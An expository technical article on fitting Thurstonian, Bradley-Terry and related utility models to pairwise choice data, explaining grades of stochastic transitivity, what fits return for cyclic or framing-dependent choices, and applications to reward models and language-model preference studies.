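# Fitting consistent utilities to intransitive or framing-dependent preference data

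## Pairwise choices, utilities and the models that connect them

Fitting a utility to someone's choices means giving each item a number, with higher numbers for the items that person tends to pick. The data are choices between pairs of items, such as two handwriting samples or two chatbot answers. Psychologists have used this method since the 1920s. Chess federations use a closely related method to rate players, and AI developers use the method to turn human judgements of chatbot answers into a training signal. Researchers now also give language models these comparisons to study the models' preferences.

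The calculation produces utilities for almost any record of pairwise choices, even when the choices are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) or change with the wording of the question. In those cases, no single set of utilities can agree with every choice.

### Preferences and utilities

A preference relation records, for any two items A and B, whether the chooser considers A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B if she considers A at least as good as B but does not consider B at least as good as A. She is indifferent if she considers each at least as good as the other.

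The relation is complete if, for every pair of options, at least one is judged at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. Neither property is guaranteed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. An experimenter who insists on an answer will still get one from her, so forced-choice data look complete even when the chooser's preferences are not.

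A utility function assigns each item a number so that A's number is at least as high as B's exactly when A is at least as good as B. For a finite set of items, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive, a standard theorem in the choice-theory notes of MIT OpenCourseWare (2015). When the relation is complete and transitive, one such function gives each item the number of items it is at least as good as, including itself. Someone who ranks tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa, and cocoa level with milk gives tea a 4, coffee a 3, and cocoa and milk a 2 each. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every item counted for B, so A's number is at least as high as B's. If A is not at least as good as B, then by completeness B is strictly better. The items counted for B then include all those counted for A, plus B itself, so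 B's number is higher.

These numbers show only the order of the preferences, so 900, 3, −7, −7 would represent the same preferences as 4, 3, 2, 2. Saying that the gap between tea and coffee is larger than the gap between coffee and cocoa requires an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful, as they are between temperatures in Celsius. Economists in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derive such a scale from choices between lotteries. The models below derive it from how often a chooser gives a different answer to the same question.

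### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

A fixed ranking cannot explain why people often choose differently when they repeat a comparison. The psychologist Louis Thurstone started from this inconsistency in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An observer who compares the same two weights, or the same two handwriting specimens, on several occasions does not always pick the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, more widely for an ambiguous specimen than for a clear one. On each occasion, the observer picks the specimen with the higher impression.

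What the researcher can observe is therefore a choice probability, the share of times that one item wins when the same pair comes up repeatedly. In a Thurstonian model each item i has a utility that varies from occasion to occasion along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, and the variances add, so

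P(i over j) = Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Let tea have a mean of 1.5 and coffee a mean of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives Φ(1/1.414), and tea wins about 76 per cent of the time. If coffee's standard deviation rises to 2 while the means stay put, tea's share falls to about 67 per cent.

Thurstone's own law was more general. It allowed the two impressions in a pair to be correlated, as when a judge's generous mood raises both, but a separate correlation for every pair would have left more unknowns than equations. He described five cases, each simpler than the last. Case V, the simplest, gives every item the same spread. He recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling", but it is now the usual textbook version, known as the Thurstone–Mosteller model. He also intended the law primarily for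 one observer who judges each pair many times. Applying it to a group of judges who each see a pair once required an extra assumption, which he thought safe unless prejudices split the group.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The other standard formula came out of chess. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* ("The calculation of tournament results as a maximum problem in probability theory"), wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength u and set the probability that i beats j at u_i / (u_i + u_j), so that a player three times as strong as the opponent wins three games in four. As Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, recounts, Zermelo tried the method on the New York masters' tournament of 1924, and the winner,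 Emanuel Lasker, wrote to him in appreciation. (Glickman dates the paper to 1928; the journal volume bears the year 1929.)

Hardly anyone else noticed. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, and it now bears their names. Most people write it with scores on a logarithmic scale, r_i = log u_i:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

With a score of 1.5 for tea and 0.5 for coffee, the probability of choosing tea is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73 per cent. The formula is simpler in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the choice probability. The log odds of choosing tea over coffee are r_tea − r_coffee, which is 1 here and would be 0 if both were equally likely to be chosen.

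In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry formula from the axiom that the ratio between the chances of choosing two items stays the same whatever else is on offer. If a diner is twice as likely to order fish as pasta from a long menu, she must also be twice as likely to order fish when those are the only two dishes. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents Luce's derivation along with many others, including some from information theory and one from the playground game of conkers.

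Both formulas come from random-utility models. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) sets out the general form for language-model training. An item's utility on a given occasion is a fixed mean plus a random shock, and the chooser picks the item with the highest utility. Independent normal shocks give the Thurstonian model, and Gumbel shocks give Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and his co-authors repeat a psychological interpretation from the 1960s, in which a sensation follows a normal distribution if it is the average of a great many small stimuli, and usually a Gumbel distribution if it is the strongest of them.

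The choice between Bradley-Terry and the equal-spread Thurstonian model seldom matters much in practice because, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the fitted results are usually very similar. Both models share a more important assumption, that each item has the same central value in every comparison, regardless of the item it is compared with or how the question is worded. This assumption restricts the patterns of choice probabilities the models can reproduce, and theorists rank the restrictions by strength as forms of "stochastic transitivity".

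### Fitting the scores

Nobody observes the scores, so researchers work backwards from the choices. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the scores under which the recorded answers would have been most probable. If w_ij is the number of times i won against j, the quantity to maximise is

log-likelihood = Σ w_ij · log P(i over j)

summed over all pairs in both directions. Suppose tea beats coffee in 15 of 20 trials. Equal scores would make each answer a coin toss. A gap of 1.10, which gives tea a 75 per cent chance, makes the observed sequence of answers nearly 14 times as probable, and no other gap does better.

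With two items, a Bradley-Terry fit can match the observed choice frequencies exactly. Ten items form 45 pairs, and ten scores cannot in general match 45 separate frequencies. The fitted scores make each item's expected total number of wins equal its actual total. The predicted frequencies for individual pairs can still be too high or too low, and these errors become important when the choices are cyclic.

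Sometimes no finite set of scores fits the data best. If tea never loses, for example, raising its score always improves the likelihood, so its fitted score grows without limit. Glickman's condition for avoiding this is that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second has beaten some item in the first. When the data don't meet this condition, researchers add a penalty on large scores or a prior assumption about their likely size.

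Even then, the fit determines only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each r_i − r_j unchanged, and so every predicted probability. Researchers fix the origin by convention, often by making the scores sum to zero, so a negative utility does not show that anyone dislikes the item, and a utility of zero does not show that anyone is neutral about it. The Thurstonian scale also has an arbitrary unit, since doubling all the means and standard deviations changes no prediction. Thurstone used one specimen's mean as the origin and its standard deviation as the unit.

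The utility differences measure how reliably a person chooses one item over another, which may not match how much they care about the choice. If a shopper always takes the cheaper of two identical tins to save a penny, the utility gap between the tins is unlimited. The gap is near zero for someone who agonises over two job offers and would choose differently on different days, even though the decision matters a great deal to them.

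### Cycles and framing

Random wavering is the one kind of inconsistency these models provide for. Two others fall outside them, and they are distinct problems.

A preference cycle occurs when a chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher George Schumm. Someone is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because of the red ball, and is indifferent between their other balls. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 only because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only because of the blue. Each choice is sensible on its own, but no utilities can fit all three, because box 1 would need a utility higher than itself.

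Many economists consider intransitive preferences irrational, and their best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp C to A, B to C, and A to B. She pays ten cents for each swap, from A to C, C to B, and B to A, and ends up with her original stamp, thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if she keeps finding each swap worth paying for, however much she has already spent, and she might notice the pattern and stop.

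People may answer the same question differently each time, so a cycle in their answers does not prove that their preferences are cyclic. Someone who tosses a fair coin for each of three pairs will produce a cycle one time in four. A cycle in the choice probabilities is better evidence, where the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time.

Framing dependence is a change in someone's choice when the same options are described, ordered or labelled differently, and it can occur with only two items. For example, a shopper might choose plain yogurt over fruit yogurt when the plain tub is labelled "95 per cent fat-free", but choose the fruit yogurt when the same plain tub is labelled "5 per cent fat". Her choices under each label could still be transitive. A researcher could restore consistency by treating the two labels as separate items, each with its own utility,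 but those utilities would then apply to descriptions. To find out what the yogurt is worth to her, the researcher would still have to decide which description counts.

One kind of framing dependence is the order effect, a tendency to pick the option in a given position or with a given label, regardless of its content. Statisticians model it as they model the advantage of playing white in chess, by adding a constant to the log odds of the favoured side. This works if the advantage is the same size for every pair. A change of wording that helps some items and hurts others needs more than one constant.

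### Reward models and language-model utilities

Chatbot developers fit Bradley-Terry scores on a large scale. People, or AI systems standing in for them, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as "logistic regression on reward differences". Because the network computes a score from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared. The developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry objective the default for pairwise data and traces it to work from 2020 and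 2022.

The same limits on interpretation apply to reward model scores. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave every training comparison unchanged. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 2 on another. So *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by tests such as held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons whose winner it predicts, and not by its raw scores.

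The second use is to measure the language model's own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a Thurstonian mean and variance to each outcome. They treat the closeness of the fit as a measure of how coherent the model's preferences are. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies the same method to 500 concepts, but reads the choice probability from the weight the model puts on each possible answer and fixes every standard deviation at 1. The 500 concepts form 124,750 pairs, and the procedure samples at most 12,500 of them. For the other nine-tenths, the choice probabilities come only from the fitted formula.

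*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) has models choose which of two tasks to carry out and fits Bradley-Terry scores with a penalty on large values. The experimenters randomized the order of the options and included a constant for position, which was large for several models. The reported scores exclude this effect, so two models can have similar scores even if one often chose by position.

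## Theory: which patterns of choice each model can represent

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 60 per cent of the time and coffee over cocoa 80 per cent of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that she picks tea over cocoa about 86 per cent of the time. The most general random-utility model allows any rate from 40 per cent upwards, which includes cases where she usually picks cocoa over tea and her choices run in a circle.

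### Three grades of stochastic transitivity

Theorists restate transitivity for choice probabilities in three strengths. Each applies to any three items for which P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least ½, and each sets a minimum for P(A over C):

- Weak: P(A over C) ≥ ½
- Moderate: P(A over C) ≥ min{ P(A over B), P(B over C) }
- Strong: P(A over C) ≥ max{ P(A over B), P(B over C) }

For the three drinks, P(A over C) must be at least 50 per cent under the weak form, 60 per cent under the moderate form and 80 per cent under the strong form. The strong form implies the moderate form, which implies the weak form. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses a slightly stricter moderate form, in which P(A over C) must exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. No finite set of data could distinguish the two versions.

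The table orders the models by what they demand.

| Model | Condition on the choice probabilities | Tea over cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Log odds sum to zero around every loop | 86% |
| Thurstonian, one common variance | Strong form and further restrictions | 86% |
| Any increasing function of one utility and decreasing function of the other | Strong form | More than 80% |
| Utility difference divided by a distance between the items | Moderate form | More than 60% |
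| Utility difference divided by any positive number specific to the pair | Weak form | More than 50% |
| Random draw from a set of rankings | Triangle inequality; more conditions from six items on | 40% or more |

The last row does not fit the sequence, because with three items it is looser than the moderate form, but with seven it excludes some patterns that satisfy even the strong form.

### The loop condition for Bradley-Terry

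Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce a set of choice probabilities exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. For three items, writing L for the log odds, the condition is

L(A over B) + L(B over C) + L(C over A) = 0

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the result for any set of items linked by comparisons, provided no choice probability is 0 or 1. One direction of the proof is immediate because, if scores exist, the sum is (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A), which equals 0.

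For the other direction, one item gets a score of zero, and every other item's score is the sum of the log odds along a chain of compared pairs from it to that starting item. Any two chains give the same score, because going out along one and back along the other makes a loop, and the log odds around any loop sum to zero. The only free choice is the starting item's score, which sets the origin of the scale.

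If the data cover every pair, checking triples is enough, because any longer loop splits into triangles whose shared sides cancel. Duncan Luce gave the condition for triples in 1959 as a rule about products:

P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(A over C) · P(C over B) · P(B over A)

Each side of the equation is the chance of a cycle in one of the two directions when the chooser faces each pair once. Someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly will therefore sometimes choose in a cycle. With the three drinks, she does so about 14 per cent of the time, equally often in each direction.

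The loop condition is much stricter than the absence of a preference cycle. If the drinker picked tea over cocoa 95 per cent of the time, her choices would satisfy the strong form, but no Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce them, because the log odds around the loop would sum to 0.41 + 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.15 rather than zero.

Uneven attention can break the condition. In Xing's model of human feedback, the log odds of a choice equal the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the judge gives that pair, plus a default tendency. Suppose three answers have values 2, 1 and 0. If attention is 1 for every pair, the values serve as scores. If the judge gives half as much attention to the pair containing the best and worst answers, all three log odds equal 1. The better answer in each pair still wins most of the time, but the loop sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

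The default term represents order effects. Suppose three answers are equally good and a judge adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing whichever answer comes first. If the experimenter always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, each answer beats the one shown after it 62 per cent of the time, and the data contain a preference cycle caused entirely by position. Presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the log odds removes the cycle.

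A default that belongs to the items does not show up in the loop sums. If a judge likes concise answers whatever their quality, every concise answer gains the same amount in every comparison. The loops still sum to zero, and the fitted scores include the preference for concision. Choices can therefore pass the loop test even when the scores measure something other than what the researcher wanted.

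### Common variance and the strong form

In the Bradley-Terry and equal-variance Thurstonian models, the choice probability rises with the difference between two scores, which guarantees the strong form. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A statistical test of the strong form on a language model's choices therefore tests both models at once.

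The reverse does not hold. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a buyer choosing between pairs of cars from a set of four. Cars 1 to 4 do 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and comfort also decreases from car 1 to car 4. The buyer always takes a car that does at least 10 kilometres per litre more than the other. Otherwise the buyer chooses by comfort, with some randomness. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 choices, car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8, car 1 beats car 3 in 7 of 8, and car 2 always beats car 4.

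The first two figures imply that the gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides makes the gap between 1 and 3 larger than the gap between 2 and 4. But car 2 beats car 4 more reliably than car 1 beats car 3, so no set of scores can produce this pattern, whatever the curve. Shah and colleagues prove that for any number of items from four upwards, some strongly transitive patterns stay a fixed average distance from every model of this type. When they simulated data from such patterns, the error of a Thurstonian fit did not shrink towards zero as the number of items grew.

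Researchers disagree about whether real choices satisfy the strong form. Shah and colleagues cite a 1997 study that rejected every specific curve but found that the strong form "usually survives scrutiny". He and Natenzon cite a 1992 review that found frequent violations, and their own examples suggest looking for violations in sets where some pairs of items are much more alike than others.

In one such example, from 1969, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85 per cent of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time when it had a different shape. Since they split evenly between the two equal rectangles, strong stochastic transitivity would have required at least 85 per cent in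 both cases.

### Separate variances and the moderate form

A Thurstonian model that gives each item its own variance can break the strong form. Let A, B and C have means 2, 1 and 0 and variances 0.125, 0.125 and 9. Then

P(A over B) = Φ(1 / √0.25) = Φ(2.00) ≈ 0.98

P(B over C) = Φ(1 / √9.125) = Φ(0.33) ≈ 0.63

P(A over C) = Φ(2 / √9.125) = Φ(0.66) ≈ 0.75

A's lead over C is twice its lead over B, but C's utility fluctuates so widely that A beats C less reliably than it beats B. The strong form would require A to beat C with probability at least 0.98, while the moderate form requires only 0.63. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each option its own variance, so it can closely fit choices that violate the strong form.

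Separate variances can never break the moderate form, and He and Natenzon show why with a more general model called moderate utility:

P(A over B) = F( (u_A − u_B) / d(A, B) )

Here F is an increasing function with F(x) = 1 − F(−x), and d is a distance between the items that measures how hard they are to compare. The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, so d(A, C) is at most d(A, B) + d(B, C). In a Thurstonian model, the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Setting every distance to 1 recovers the models in which only the score difference matters.

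Their theorem is that choice probabilities over a finite set fit this model if and only if they satisfy the moderate form. To see that the model implies the moderate form, suppose u_A ≥ u_B ≥ u_C. In the ratio that determines P(A over C), the numerator is the sum of the utility gaps between A and B and between B and C, and the denominator is at most the sum of the distances between the same pairs. The ratio is therefore at least a weighted average of the ratios for A over B and B over C, so it cannot fall below the smaller of them.

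To prove the converse, He and Natenzon construct the utilities and distances. They number the items in order of majority preference, giving equal numbers to items that split evenly, and use these numbers as utilities. They then assign each pair a distance, which is shorter relative to the utility gap when the choice is more decisive. Finally, they check that these distances obey the triangle inequality, using the moderate form of transitivity to complete the argument for three items in descending order of preference.

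The utilities in this proof are ranks, but other utilities would also work. Pairwise choices over a finite set reveal the order of the utilities and some facts about which pairs are harder to compare, but not the sizes of the utility differences. The Bradley-Terry model determines those sizes by assuming that every pair is equally easy to compare.

He and Natenzon illustrate the problem with a story from the statistician Leonard Savage. A child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child always prefers it to the first, but still hesitates between it and the pony. To fit these choices, a Bradley-Terry model would have to give the bell almost no value in one comparison and a great deal in the other. The moderate-utility model fits them by giving the bell a small value and placing the two bicycles close together.

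Giving each item its own variance only partly solves this. With independent utilities, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two items' variances. If two bicycles are easy to compare with each other, and so are two ponies, all four variances must be small, so comparing a bicycle with a pony must be easy too. Making only the mixed comparisons hard requires the correlations in Thurstone's general law.

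He and Natenzon measure how much the moderate form rules out by counting the possible orders of the choice probabilities, from most to least decisive. Of the orders that the weak form allows, the moderate form excludes a third with three items, more than three-quarters with four, and more than sixteen-seventeenths with five. They take this as evidence of predictive power. However, Shah and colleagues prove that when a researcher sees only one choice from each pair, assuming the moderate form barely improves the worst-case accuracy of the estimated probabilities over assuming nothing. Assuming the strong form improves it greatly. The moderate form thus helps most when a researcher already knows many of the probabilities precisely and wants to predict the rest.

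### Random utility and majority cycles

The Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models exclude majority cycles, but random utility models in general do not. Ties aside, a random utility model assumes only that the chooser has some ranking of the items on each occasion and picks the higher-ranked of the two items offered. The rankings can occur with any probabilities.

Suppose three rankings are equally likely: ABC, BCA and CAB. A ranks above B in the first and third, B above C in the first and second, and C above A in the second and third. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Every choice follows a transitive ranking, yet the choice probabilities violate even weak stochastic transitivity. Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in 1785, and three equal groups of annotators, each with a different one of these rankings, would also produce it.

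Preferences can form a cycle even when the utilities are independent. Let A's utility be 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7, all drawn independently. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations, although all three have the same mean. Normally distributed utilities cannot produce such a cycle, because the item with the higher mean then wins more than half the time whatever the variances are.

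Mixtures of rankings do limit how strong a cycle can be. For any three items,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

This is also called the triangle inequality. No ranking can put x above y, y above z and z above x, so at most two of these hold in any ranking, and their probabilities sum to at most 2. Replacing P(z over x) with 1 − P(x over z) gives P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1. Condorcet's pattern, with three probabilities of two-thirds, reaches the limit of 2. In a three-item cycle where each item beats the next 70 per cent of the time, the probabilities sum to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce it.

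Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) explain in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* that, for up to five items, some mixture of rankings reproduces a set of choice probabilities if and only if all the triangle inequalities hold. With five items, only 5 per cent of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy them all.

With six items, the triangle inequalities no longer guarantee that a probability distribution over rankings can produce the choice probabilities. He and Natenzon give an example in which 1 and 2 always beat 3, 4 always beats 5 and 6, 2 always beats 5, and 1 always beats 6. Any ranking that puts 3 above 4 must then have the order 2, 3, 4, 6, so it cannot put 6 above 2. By similar reasoning, no ranking can put 3 above 4 and 5 above 1, or 5 above 1 and 6 above 2. The probabilities of these three events can therefore sum to at most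 1. In the example each is close to one-half, so no distribution over rankings fits. Yet the choice probabilities satisfy the moderate form, which guarantees every triangle inequality.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives a similar example with seven items that satisfies the strong form. Choices between items one or two places apart in the order split almost evenly, while choices between items three or more places apart are almost certain. No mixture of rankings can produce this pattern, because nearly half the rankings would have to reverse each close pair while almost all of them agreed on the distant pairs. No complete list of the conditions is known for larger sets, and the number of conditions grows exponentially.

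Random utility and the grades of transitivity therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 60 per cent of the time. These figures satisfy weak transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds 1. Condorcet's pattern satisfies the triangle inequality but violates weak transitivity.

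Many datasets fit both accounts. Si cites an experiment on snacks in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 per cent. These figures violate strong stochastic transitivity, and one explanation is that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But a population whose members have fixed rankings and find no comparison difficult would give the same figures if 58 per cent ranked KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 3 per cent ranked KitKat first and M&M's last, 23 per cent ranked Fruit Snacks first and M&M's last, and 16 per cent ranked Fruit Snacks first and KitKat last.

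### What "transitive" means in different papers

A random-utility model does not guarantee choices that are transitive on average. Some papers obscure this by using "transitive" to describe the individual rankings in a mixture rather than the average choices. Yu and colleagues asked 13 people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a brain region involved in valuing options, to choose repeatedly among artworks, chocolate brands and gambles. None of the 39 tests rejected a mixture of rankings, and Yu and colleagues concluded that these people's preferences were variable but "fundamentally transitive".

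One participant chose gamble B over gamble A in 10 of 15 trials, A over C in 10 of 15, and C over B in 8 of 15. These majorities form a cycle, but the frequencies satisfy every triangle inequality and so pass the test. Eight out of 15 is too close to an even split to establish a real cycle. Still, passing the test does not show that a person's choices are transitive on average, because data with cyclic majorities can pass it.

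Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, object to the related habit of treating anyone whose choices fit a random-utility model as rational. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin before each statement to decide whether to speak as a firm Republican or a socialist. Two fixed rankings describe the politician perfectly, but few people would call the behaviour rational. In data from two well-known experiments, they found that the choices of 4 of 26 people fitted a random-utility model but violated the weak form. Their objection concerns individuals, since in a model of a population the different rankings can belong to different people, each of whom is consistent.

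*Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) uses "transitive" in yet another sense, to mean that the options' values do not affect one another. It proves that a broad class of nontransitive preferences produces the same behaviour as a model of random choice that is transitive in this sense. In that model, each option has its own value, and the chooser picks probabilities that maximise the average value minus a cost that depends on the probabilities. But the paper defines the model for one menu at a time, so each pair of options can have its own cost function. Three options of equal value could then form a cycle in which each beats the next 70 per cent of the time, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

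## Theory: what the fit returns when choices are cyclic

Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90 per cent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and it is too strong for any mixture of fixed rankings to produce. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives A, B and C the same score, as it would if the person had tossed a coin for every choice.

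### The closest Bradley-Terry probabilities

The fit settles on equal scores because they bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the true ones. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the chooser picks an item with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is the average extra surprise per choice, in bits, from predicting q when the true probability is p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and it is largest for confident mistakes. If the true probability is 0.9, the divergence is 0.53 bits for a prediction of 0.5 and 2.54 bits for a prediction of 0.1.

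Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training minimises the average of this divergence over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Their proof splits the average loss for a pair, −p · log₂ q − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − q), into D(p ‖ q) plus the entropy of p. The entropy reflects the chooser's randomness and does not depend on the scores, so the scores with the lowest loss also have the lowest divergence.

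For the 90 per cent cycle, the entropy is 0.47 bits per comparison and the divergence is 0.53. The total is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss, although anyone who knew the cycle could predict nine choices in ten. Collecting more data would give more precise estimates of the closest Bradley-Terry probabilities, but it would not reduce the 0.53 bits.

A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item, like the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models, can reduce the divergence to about 0.35 bits. One way is to match the choice between A and B exactly and give C a variance so large that its comparisons with A and B become 50/50. Treating A or B as the noisy item fits equally well, so there are three quite different sets of utilities, each of which makes the cycle look like one very ambiguous item, and the data don't determine which set the procedure returns.

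A perfect fit need not come from consistent judgement. Suppose a developer pairs an answer from a strong chatbot with an independently drawn answer from a weak one, and always records the strong chatbot's answer as the winner, without anyone judging either answer. Pukdee and colleagues' results imply that Bradley-Terry scores can then reproduce the choice probabilities exactly, so the loops all sum to zero. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the strong chatbot's probability of producing it to the weak one's.

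### Win totals and the Borda order

As the first section noted, the fitted scores make each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. The reason is that the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to r_i is the gap between the two, which must be zero at the maximum. If i and j met n_ij times, the condition is

Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij · P(i over j)

So once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the scores depend only on each item's total wins, not on which opponents it beat. In the 90 per cent cycle, with 100 comparisons per pair, each item wins 90 times against one opponent and 10 times against the other. That makes 100 wins in 200 comparisons, which is what equal scores predict.

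In a balanced design, where every pair meets equally often, this condition also determines the ranking. If A's fitted score is higher than B's, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a better chance than B against every other item, and a better than even chance against B itself. A's predicted total of wins is then higher than B's. Since predicted totals equal actual totals, A must have won more often. The fitted scores therefore rank the items in the same order as their average win rates, also called Borda scores.

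This argument holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, as long as the curve rises everywhere. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) studies a variant that estimates the curve from the data and allows flat stretches, where two items can have different scores but the same predicted win rates. The paper recommends ranking by predicted Borda score instead.

Many people would accept the Borda order as a sensible ranking anyway. Hamilton and colleagues describe ranking by number of wins as a strong norm in balanced sports tournaments, and note that Rubinstein derived it from axioms in 1980. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a study of leaderboards that rank AI models by votes, points out that the equivalence can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others.

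### Cycles help the fit converge

To check the first section's condition for finite scores, a researcher can draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Finite scores exist, and are unique once the origin is fixed, if and only if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) credits this result to Lester Ford in 1957. Linking all the items through comparisons is not enough, because the condition also depends on which items win. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that a researcher can therefore check it only after seeing the results.

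Cyclic choices easily meet the condition for finite fitted scores. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a chain of wins leads from each option to every other, and the fitted scores are finite and equal. A chooser who always follows one strict ranking fails the condition however many questions she answers, because her favourite never loses. Convergence to finite scores therefore does not show that preferences are consistent.

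When the scores are infinite, a researcher may still be able to report win rates. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* proposes a "round-robin winning percentage", the average of an item's estimated chances of beating each of the others. A favourite that never loses gets 100 per cent instead of an infinite score.

### The score part and the cyclic component

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, split pairwise data into a part that scores can represent and a part that they cannot. Applied to log odds, the split is

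L(i over j) = (s_i − s_j) + c_ij

The scores s_i minimise the squared error, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. The residual c_ij is the cyclic component. Its weighted sum over an item's opponents is zero, so an item's positive residuals against some opponents cancel its negative residuals against others. The score differences and the cyclic component are orthogonal, so their weighted sums of squares add up to that of the log odds, and a researcher can calculate what share of the total is cyclic.

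If every pair has equal weight, s_i is i's average log odds against all the items, counting zero for itself. The choices of the drinker in the last section satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but her log odds sum to −1.15 around the loop. Her cyclic component is therefore −0.38 for each pair, and in the score part, tea is 0.79 above coffee and coffee is 1.77 above cocoa. The cyclic component accounts for about 4 per cent of her squared log odds.

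A cyclic component thus produces a preference cycle only if it is large enough, and Singh and Davidov (2024) calculate the threshold in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. Suppose three items lie at equal intervals on the score scale, and the cyclic component favours the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The strong form holds as long as the cyclic component is no more than half the interval. The weak form holds until the component reaches twice the interval, and beyond that the majority preferences form a cycle. For the same reason, Singh and Davidov (2026) caution in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that data which fail their test of the score model are likely, but not certain, to be intransitive.

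With many items, the cyclic component has far more degrees of freedom than the score differences. For n items, the cyclic component has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 and the score differences have n − 1. That is 36 and 9 for 10 items, and 124,251 and 499 for the 500 concepts in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*.

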